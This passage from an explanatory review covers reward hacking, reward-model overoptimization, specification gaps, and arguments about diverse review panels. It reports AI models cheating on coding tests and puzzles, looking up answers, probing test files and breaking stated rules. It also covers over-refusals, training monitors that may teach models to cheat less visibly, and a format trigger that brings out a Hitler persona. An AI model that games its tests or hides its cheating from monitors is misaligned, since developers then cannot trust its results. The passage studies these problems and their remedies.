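In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The share was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 percent for those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. Models also met 65.2 percent of the requirements in developers' existing prompts without being told. Someone who remembers a rare but important condition may therefore contribute much more to a prompt than someone who adds another general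 rule.

Compliance with unstated requirements was also less stable across model versions. When a developer switched to a newer version of the same model, compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. After one update in 2024, GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to write text that was easy to skim. As with a change of random seed, behavior covered by the specification mostly holds, while the rest can shift.

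Stating every requirement was not a good solution for the models in this study. They met 98.7 percent of requirements stated one at a time, but when 19 were stated together, GPT-4o met 85.0 percent and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 percent. Today's models probably handle long lists better, but some requirements conflict, so even a more capable model could not meet all of them.

Yang and colleagues had more success with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state in the prompt, while scoring answers against all 20. It raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. The program could select which requirements to state only because people had already decided which ones mattered.

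### Disagreement over written rules

AI companies also write general rulebooks for their models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for unclear rules by finding requests on which models disagree. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and paired them at random. Language models then wrote more than 410,000 requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph without caveats promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

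Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favor of it). Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. For example, scores of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 give a disagreement of about 0.6, while scores of 6, 6, 6, 0 and 0 give about 2.9. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

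They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed rulebook public at the time. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. All five answers failed the check, meaning that they broke the rules or their status was unclear, in 9.7 percent of requests with high disagreement and 0.7 percent of those with low disagreement. Five very different answers should be more likely than five similar ones to include an acceptable one, so when none is acceptable, the rules themselves may be at fault. In one such case, refusing the request went against the rule to assume that users mean well, while answering it went against the rules on safety.

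The judges often interpreted the rules differently. Any two agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Because a curriculum that omitted both contained nothing false, o3 accepted it, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission violated the requirement to be factual. Zhang and colleagues examined these disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights.

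Disagreement can therefore help find unclear rules, but it doesn't prove that the rules are unclear. In about nine out of ten requests with high disagreement, at least one answer passed. Sometimes the rules allowed a range of answers. For instance, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun for self-defense, but only some suggested safer alternatives, and the judges accepted every answer. Disagreement can also have causes unrelated to the rules. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed on harmless biology questions mainly because Opus had an additional safety filter.

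Agreement between models can also be misleading. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the Model Spec's commitment to present any point of view, and attribute it to a conflict between that commitment and the Spec's rules on accuracy. Searching for disagreement would not have found this case, just as comparing pneumonia detectors would not reveal a shortcut that all of them had learned.

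Where the rules were ambiguous, Claude models tended toward ethical responsibility, Gemini models toward emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok toward efficiency. A company that leaves a question open in its rulebook may therefore get a consistent answer from its model that nobody at the company deliberately chose.

### What data can settle and what people must decide

Better data can fill a gap when the designers already know what they want but the training examples fail to show it. Putting coins in new places, using longer games and equalizing pneumonia rates at both hospitals all did this. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would do the same. People may have to collect or label such data, but diverse viewpoints add little to the labeling, since almost anyone can tell a cow from a camel. Labeling a tumor takes a pathologist, who is needed for expertise rather than a different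 viewpoint.

People with different experience can contribute more before that, by pointing out what should vary in the data. Lee and colleagues' method can separate the animal from the background only if its unlabeled pictures include some unusual combinations of the two. Someone who has worked in another hospital might know that its cameras or X-ray labels are different. Developers who had never thought about stereotypes would have had no reason to run the test that revealed differences between the BERT models. These benefits are plausible, but none of the experiments compared a diverse group of contributors with a uniform one.

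Other gaps are about what people want, and more observations of the world cannot fill them. No number of mazes will show whether the designer wanted lines or yellow objects. A harder question of the same kind is whether a chatbot should help a parent leave evolution out of a curriculum, because informed people will disagree. Data can include their answers, but someone must still choose whom to ask and how to combine what they say.

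The way judgments are combined can change the results a great deal. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if even one of three people thought it important. Zhang and colleagues used the majority view of their three judges to get the figure of 9.7 percent for requests with high disagreement. The figure rose to 49.4 percent when they counted an answer as a failure if any one judge objected.

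## Experiments on technical remedies

A system that optimizes a reward model's score also exploits the reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, was the first to measure this effect systematically. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the team replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

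They tried two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The measure of optimization was the KL divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell, following these curves:

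Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gold score, set to zero for the original model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α reflects how much optimization improves quality, and β reflects how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. Both coefficients differ between methods and depend on the proxy's size and the amount of its training data.

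Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these invented values, quality peaks at 147 answers, and the answer picked from 60,000 is worse than the one picked from 10, despite its higher proxy score. The team chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for 60,000.

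Larger proxies and more labels improved gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons did little better than chance. The usual KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

Fresh ratings should help more. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts a gain of βd ln k. With α at 1, β at 0.25 and d at 4, using four stages instead of one would raise the final score from 2.6 to 4.0. These figures are predictions, and they assume that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

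Removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have worsened it.

These experiments use a gold model in place of human raters, so they leave out the raters' own mistakes, such as approving a robotic claw that only seems to hold an object. Even if a remedy eliminated overoptimization in this setting, a system trained on human ratings would still learn from those mistakes.

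### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, because an error in one model may be absent from another. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five in a set-up much like OpenAI's. They also ran a version with 25 percent of the labels wrong, because human raters often disagree at least that much.

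The researchers compared three ways of combining the five models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the models score one answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all five score another answer 3.5. The first answer ranks higher by the mean, 4 to 3.5, because one model gave it an 8. The second ranks higher by the lowest score, 3.5 to 3, and by the mean minus half the variance, 3.5 to 2.

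In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved final quality by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. The two cautious rules prevented overoptimization entirely, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty, while a single reward model needed one 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

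These ensembles required fairly few computing resources because all five members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed of their final training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the resources needed further by giving one shared model three separate scoring outputs.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. The human ratings had left the reward models underspecified, as ordinary training data had done with the image classifiers and medical models.

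Ensembles with separately pretrained members worked better than those with shared pretraining. On a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the optimized summaries above the original model's in 85.3 percent of cases when optimization used a single reward model, 87.3 percent when it used an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90 percent when it used one with separate pretraining. The rule for combining the members' scores made little difference, unlike in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

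Even the best ensembles of reward models did not stop gaming. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length. Those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and lost their numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to be wrong. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble gave the change a higher score. Reward models are most likely to give conflicting scores to answers near the boundary between good and bad, but optimization can produce answers very different from any that were rated, and there all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

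If each ensemble member's error has a variance of 1, half of it common to all members and half independent, averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. Averaging a thousand would reduce it only to about 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as an ensemble grows, the optimized language model approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce, including any bias the members share.

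The ensemble members in these experiments all learned from the same ratings, so pretraining them separately could not correct anything the raters had missed. Ratings from different people might correct these omissions, if those people's errors are more independent.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Ensembles assume that the training data reflect what people want, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer has left something out. Its robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

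In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She prefers dirt to grass and never thinks of lava. The robot considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the engineer would have been to write this one if each were true. The method assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(cV),

where V is the true reward that a robot following the written reward would earn in the training environment, and c represents how good the engineer is at writing rewards. If the true value of crossing lava were −10, 0 or +10, V would be the same, because the training environment has no lava. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava at all, whatever number it happens to assign.

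The robot then plans for the worst plausible case. If a shortcut across one lava cell saves two points' worth of walking but the worst case is a loss of eight points, the robot goes around. The same reasoning applies to some kinds of gaming. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every training cell but not for lava, which one of them registered as the target. The robot could not tell from the training environment which sensor mattered, so it chose a target that both registered.

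In simulation, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate signal for each type of terrain. It did worse when it relied on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, and which therefore labeled lava as one of these. The designer in these tests was also simulated.

A cautious robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as unexpected lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having it ask the designer about unfamiliar things. Their method requires heavy computation, and it works only if something close to the true reward is among the possibilities the robot considers. It also assumes that designers make independent errors, not systematic ones. A second designer who had worked near lava could immediately say whether the robot should avoid it, but only if somebody knew to ask.

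### Repairing tests and environments

Developers of coding agents usually take the more direct approach of closing loopholes. This prevented most exploits in Thaman's benchmark. Keeping loopholes closed is harder during training, when the model may find new ones.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes an attempt to prevent cheating on tasks based on real software repairs. The team first deleted later versions of the code, which could reveal the answer, and cut internet access where a task did not need it. After that, most kinds of tampering were no longer associated with a higher pass rate. Runs that interfered with the testing software passed 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent of all runs. However, the 4.3 percent of runs that looked up a published solution still passed more often than average, at 72.3 percent.

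The team therefore added a monitor that compares each run's commands, web requests and edits with a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward if any match. At regular intervals during training, an AI reviewer searches recent runs for new tricks and adds them to the list. Averaged over three test sets, the share of runs that passed using a detected shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. The overall pass rate, the sum of these figures, fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent, so a developer who looked only at passes would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

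These figures probably overstate how well the remedy works, because the monitor used in training also determined which runs counted as clean. A model that had learned to evade the monitor would look the same as one that had stopped cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) warns that punishing detected cheating can teach models to cheat less visibly, and suggests using detection to find and fix the flaw in the scoring software. Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat, but this helps only as long as the model writes such plans down.

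The Qwen team also filtered out underspecified tasks by having a language model check whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions that no agent could read, and some tests required solutions to reproduce a typo from the original code. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to have such defects than tasks it usually solved, so part of their apparent difficulty came from missing information. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

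Environment designers increasingly search for loopholes by attacking their own tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark from November, has defenses against four kinds of shortcut:

- reading the expected answers or changing the score
- interfering with the timing of a program
- passing the work to existing software or copying it with the names changed
- editing a configuration file without upgrading the system it describes

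Its developers tested these defenses with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work.

AI models can do some of the work of finding and fixing exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that smaller models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired tests well enough that attacks by stronger agents succeeded less often on three benchmarks. Because models can cheaply make thousands of attempts to find exploits, human reviewers are more likely to add something where a loophole depends on knowledge of how people will use the result.

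No repair seems likely to be permanent. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. Anthropic likewise writes, in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, that reducing reward hacking during training gets harder as models advance. It had published the same point on August 31, and has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behavior. It also added a hacking test with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks, because its earlier checks had not shown how severe the problem was.

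### Telling models not to cheat

An instruction is easy to add to a prompt, but early results were discouraging. In 2025, METR tested four instructions on a programming task on which OpenAI's o3 often cheated, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. o3 understood that cheating was not what the user wanted, since it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one such plan followed the user's intention.

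Newer models respond better to instructions not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles that required exploiting a weakness in a program to find a hidden piece of text. They compared three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told models to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's own files. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions, warned of monitoring and threatened automatic failure.

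| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Puzzles solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |

Some models that would otherwise have looked up an answer could evidently find it themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 went from cheating in 65.2 percent of runs to none, and its honest solutions rose from 8 to 14. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, so a difference of four puzzles or fewer for a single model could easily be chance, but the overall decline in cheating is much too large to be chance.

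Part of the decline may reflect a clearer specification rather than greater honesty. The baseline condition gave models a web search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions, and nearly all the cheating in that condition involved web searches. Runs with this kind of cheating fell from 161 to 25 under the severe prompt. Runs in which a model probed the test's own files, which is harder to mistake for permitted research, rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did so only when the prompt forbade it. In seven runs under the severe prompt, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

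The severe prompt combined a longer list with a threat, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered. The puzzles also had few likely exploits, and these were obvious, unlike the numerical overflow that the aircraft controllers exploited. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend the prompts as a first layer of protection but still consider isolated test environments necessary.

### Inoculation prompting

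Some cheating will probably persist during training despite these measures, and its effects may spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that when models learned to reward hack, their scores on tests of broader misalignment clearly worsened. Training runs in which the model never learned to hack showed no such change. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad behavior to others "emergent misalignment".

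Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from its own cheating. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, such as an instruction to hard-code the answers a test expects. The model can then associate the behavior with the request instead of adopting it as a general habit. Users do not make that request, so the behavior should be less common after training.

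In *Shallow Beliefs*, models whose training prompts presented hacking as acceptable still learned to hack, but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that never learned to hack. The researchers also tried to teach the same idea through invented documents. Those models came to assert, even under hostile questioning, that hacking was compatible with good behavior, but this did not protect them from emergent misalignment. The context in which a model learns to cheat apparently matters more than what it asserts about its cheating.

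Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, and that a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found it substantially reduced emergent misalignment in that setting. Their own experiments suggest that it can also hide the problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the added prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model seemed much better behaved in ordinary tests, but gave misaligned answers when given a harmless prompt to be direct and honest.

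In another experiment, 90 training examples led a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. An inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters, added during training, reduced the rate to nearly zero in most training runs. Using the same prompt at test time raised the rate to almost 100 percent. In some runs, a prompt forbidding unexpected characters also triggered the persona.

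The effect was weaker when training more closely resembled what AI companies do. Models that learned to lie about trivia from their own answers gave misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time under the original inoculation prompt, compared with about 22 percent for models that learned from another model's answers. The misalignment disappeared with harmless prompts of a similar form. This held for GPT-4.1 but not for every model. The experiments show that a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence that inoculation has worked. However, they used small sets of example answers instead of reinforcement learning, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in released models.

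### Effects and costs compared

The remedies target different failures and their effects are in different units, so the figures below do not rank them.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | Prevents overoptimization if large enough (Coste and colleagues) | Lower quality |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | Quality up about 30% with clean labels, 75% with noisy ones (Coste and colleagues) | Several reward models to train; shared errors remain |
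| Ensemble with separate pretraining | Win rate up from 85.3% to 90% (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Several pretraining runs; shared errors remain |
| Inverse reward design | Reliable avoidance of lava in simple simulations (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Heavy computation; avoids good surprises too |
| Protected tests and files | Exploit rate down from 6.5% to 0.8% (Thaman) | Engineering work for each environment |
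| Monitoring during training | Passes by detected shortcuts down from 28.57% to 0.56% (*The Verification Horizon*) | Constant updating; may teach evasion |
| Severe instructions | Attempted cheating down from 33.0% to 8.5% (Kouremetis and colleagues) | Almost free; requires knowing the likely exploits |
| Inoculation prompting | Misalignment close to that of models that never hacked (*Shallow Beliefs*) | Does not stop the hacking; certain prompts may bring misalignment back |

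A trial of diverse reviewers should therefore start from a system that already has the easy remedies. A panel that suggested only the prohibitions in the severe prompt would add nothing, since one person can write that paragraph in a few minutes. The trial would need about 500 runs per condition to detect a halving of the 8.5 percent rate, compared with about 100 for the 33.0 percent rate.

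## Formal and philosophical arguments about diverse groups

Suppose five people review a specification that omits something important, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing the omission. At least one of them will notice it 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but a majority will notice it only 16 percent of the time. A designer is therefore much more likely to fix the omission by following up every objection than by taking a vote on whether the specification is complete. The benefit of having several reviewers also depends on how they differ.

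| Five reviewers | At least one notices | A majority notices |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 30% chance | 83% | 16% |
| Thinking exactly alike, with a 30% chance | 30% | 30% |
| One specialist with a 90% chance, four people with none | 90% | 0% |
| Nobody able to foresee the exploit | 0% | 0% |

The panel with the specialist catches the omission more often than five reviewers who each have a 30 percent chance of noticing it, even though its own members average only 18 percent. This is the simplest argument for mixed panels, and it holds only if somebody acts on one reviewer's objection. When nobody can foresee an exploit, extra reviewers don't help, and designers can find it only by running the system.

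Following up every objection also means checking more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a harmless rule 10 percent of the time, about 41 percent of harmless rules will draw an objection from at least one of the five, while fewer than 1 percent will draw objections from a majority. The extra false alarms are tolerable when somebody can check an objection easily, for instance by trying the suggested exploit in a simulator.

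### When a majority is reliable

The French mathematician Condorcet published a mathematical defense of majority voting in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem concerns a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent, and assumes that voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. In a jury of 101, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each member is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each member is right 40 percent of the time.

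The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability justifies both, and *Jury Theorems*, a review by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), describes a fundamental tension between them. Suppose reviewers judge whether specifications are safe. Each reviewer is right 75 percent of the time on the three quarters of specifications that are straightforward, and 15 percent of the time on the rest, which have a well-hidden loophole. Average accuracy is 60 percent, as in the first jury, but a panel of 101 will be right only about 75 percent of the time, because it will get nearly all the straightforward cases right and nearly all the others wrong. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not help.

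A vote works best on questions that most people get right, such as which of two explanations is clearer. Most reviewers miss a subtle exploit, so a designer looking for exploits should collect objections and check each one instead of taking a vote.

### Whether diversity can outweigh ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that a group can gain from diversity even if its members are individually less able. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and simple programs search for a high value. Each program has three step sizes between 1 and 12. A program with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with 4 and 11, and keeps cycling through its steps until none of them leads to a higher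 value. In a group, each program starts where the previous one stopped, so the group gets stuck only at points where every member is stuck.

Over 50 trials, groups of ten randomly chosen programs reached an average value of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for groups of the ten programs that did best alone. The best programs tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places. The randomly chosen programs were also nearly as able individually. In one representative run, the best program averaged 87.3 on its own and the worst averaged 84.3.

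Hong and Page also prove a theorem meant to explain this result. It assumes that no program always finds the best answer, that one program is better than all the others, and that whenever a program gets stuck short of the best answer, another in the pool can improve on it. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group outperforms an equally large group of top performers chosen from a still larger pool. For specifications, the last assumption would mean that somebody in the pool can see an improvement for every flaw, so the theorem does not cover exploits that nobody can foresee.

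The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that the theorem is false as stated, because it overlooks ties between solutions, and trivial once corrected. The corrected theorem can be illustrated with a die whose six faces each stand for a different program. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six programs, which by assumption find the best answer together. The best fifty of 10,000 rolls will all be copies of the best program, and fifty copies do no better than one. Human colleagues do not duplicate each other's work in this way, so the theorem has little bearing on hiring.

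Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random group. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the original result. This objection is weaker because it relies on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compares steps position by position. A program with steps of 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one with steps of 9, 5 and 6, even though both get stuck at the same points and so neither can improve on the other's answer.

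In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer defends diversity as the explanation. According to Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Singer proposes measuring how much of the range of possible methods a group's members cover together. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues add that some diverse groups regularly outperform random ones. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but values her discussion of randomization.

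Grim and colleagues reproduced the simulation but also found a more serious limitation. Random groups won 97.6 percent of their 1,000 runs. However, because neighboring points have unrelated values, a program that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, so the "best" programs were lucky rather than expert. When the researchers made values change more smoothly, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. Duijf notes that diverse groups still won in Grim and colleagues' study when the pool of methods was wide enough.

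The search for loopholes probably resembles both versions. Some exploits recur, which favors reviewers who know past cases, but others have surprised experts in the relevant field, which favors a wider search.

These models cannot show how much weight to give each consideration. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from another replication that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) derives an "ability trumps diversity" theorem from revised assumptions. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the original theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases but defends the "baton-passing" mechanism behind it. In this mechanism, one person makes progress from the point where another got stuck. Designers could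 use it by giving each reviewer the previous reviewer's improved version.

The mechanism requires functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent and solve problems. Differences in identity, such as ethnicity or gender, do not guarantee functional diversity. Hong and Page also warn that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust, which their model leaves out.

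### Standpoints and productive disagreement

Standpoint epistemology, a branch of feminist philosophy, gives a reason to expect some people to notice what others miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher summarize it in three theses. First, people's social situation partly determines what they are in a position to know. Second, a standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people develop by reflecting together on a form of oppression and resisting it. Third, such a standpoint can give those who hold it better knowledge of the matters it concerns.

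The second thesis implies that belonging to a marginalized group does not automatically give someone the standpoint, and that outsiders can acquire it by working with members of the group. For recruitment, Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy organizations instead of filling demographic quotas.

The advantage is also limited to particular subjects. A disability advocate may know how a benefits system would mishandle a condition that varies from day to day, but would have no special insight into numerical overflow in a flight simulator. Readers who doubt standpoint theory can still accept the weaker claim that people with different experiences have different evidence.

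Fazelpour and Fleisher give further reasons to value disagreement itself. People who expect to be challenged bring better evidence, and each side examines the other's case more closely than its own, which is why groups that disagree do better on certain logic puzzles. Disagreement is also evidence about reliability. If raters often disagreed about a certain kind of post, developers should be less confident in a classifier trained on their labels.

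These benefits depend on several conditions:

- The task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge from a particular situation. It need not be subjective, since doctors also disagree about clinical data.
- The participants differ in ways relevant to the task.
- They can respond to one another, or at least see one another's reasons.
- They have roughly equal standing, in an organization that welcomes dissent.
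- The record preserves their disagreements and reasons along with the final label.

The relevance condition matters because an argument for dissent in general would also support adding people with unfounded views to every panel. Meeting the conditions also has drawbacks, since discussion takes time and can cause friction. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest limiting who talks to whom, or having participants exchange written reasons.

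In their example of a lone objection, an evaluator spots a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with a system's output. Majority voting would discard her judgment as an outlier, but colleagues could check it if she explained it in writing. They argue that the benefits of diversity do not come from aggregating isolated judgments. This argument is convincing for votes and averages but too strong for omissions, since five reviewers who never meet still catch 83 percent of omissions if somebody reads every objection.

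Duijf's model helps show why reasons can be more useful than opinions. It distinguishes groups whose members share only their conclusions from groups whose members share their evidence. Suppose three reviewers each read three different logs to decide whether an agent cheated. Two of them each find one suspicious log and two innocent ones, so they vote "innocent". The third finds three suspicious logs and votes "cheated". The group votes two to one for innocence, but if the reviewers pooled their evidence, they would see that five of the nine logs are suspicious. Pooling can also mislead if several people repeat the same piece of evidence and the group counts it more than once.

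### From many rankings to one

A designer can keep every valid objection, but an objective used in training must rank one behavior above another even when people disagree about which is better. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
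- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, whatever they think of C.
- No single person dictates the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reasonable methods still exist, but each must violate one of the conditions or use more information than rankings, such as how strongly people feel about each option.

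In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model trained on human preferences implicitly combines judgments across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others in a paired comparison. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a passing mistake, or the criterion the rater had in mind.

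The proof uses the fact that when training reaches the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins, summed over all opponents, equals its actual number. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so answers with more total wins must have higher scores. The full proof also covers a common adjustment that keeps scores from growing too large. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a model free to give each answer any score.

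Suppose raters compare three reports that a coding agent could write after two tests fail. Report A admits the failures, B is a polished report that hides them, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty percent of raters rank them A-B-C, and 40 percent rank them B-C-A.

| Report | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: admits the failures | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.00 |
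| B: hides them, polished | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C: hides them, clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers the honest report to each of the others, yet B gets the highest score because it always beats C. An agent trained to maximize this score would hide the failures. Without C, the honest report would have won. The choice of answers to compare is therefore part of the specification, although developers may not think of it that way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as it does here. The paper also notes that the comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes as developers collect data.

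Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent who prefer honesty falsely ranked the reports A-C-B, the averages would be 60 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 50 percent for C, so A, the honest report, would win. Misreporting leads to a better result in this example, but a group that wanted a harmful behavior could use the same tactic.

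Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers. Most of them prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information would slightly inconvenience 80 percent of students, who would each lose one point, and help the other 20 percent, who would each gain 50. Mentioning the grant would then benefit students by 9.2 points on average but lose 80 percent of comparisons.

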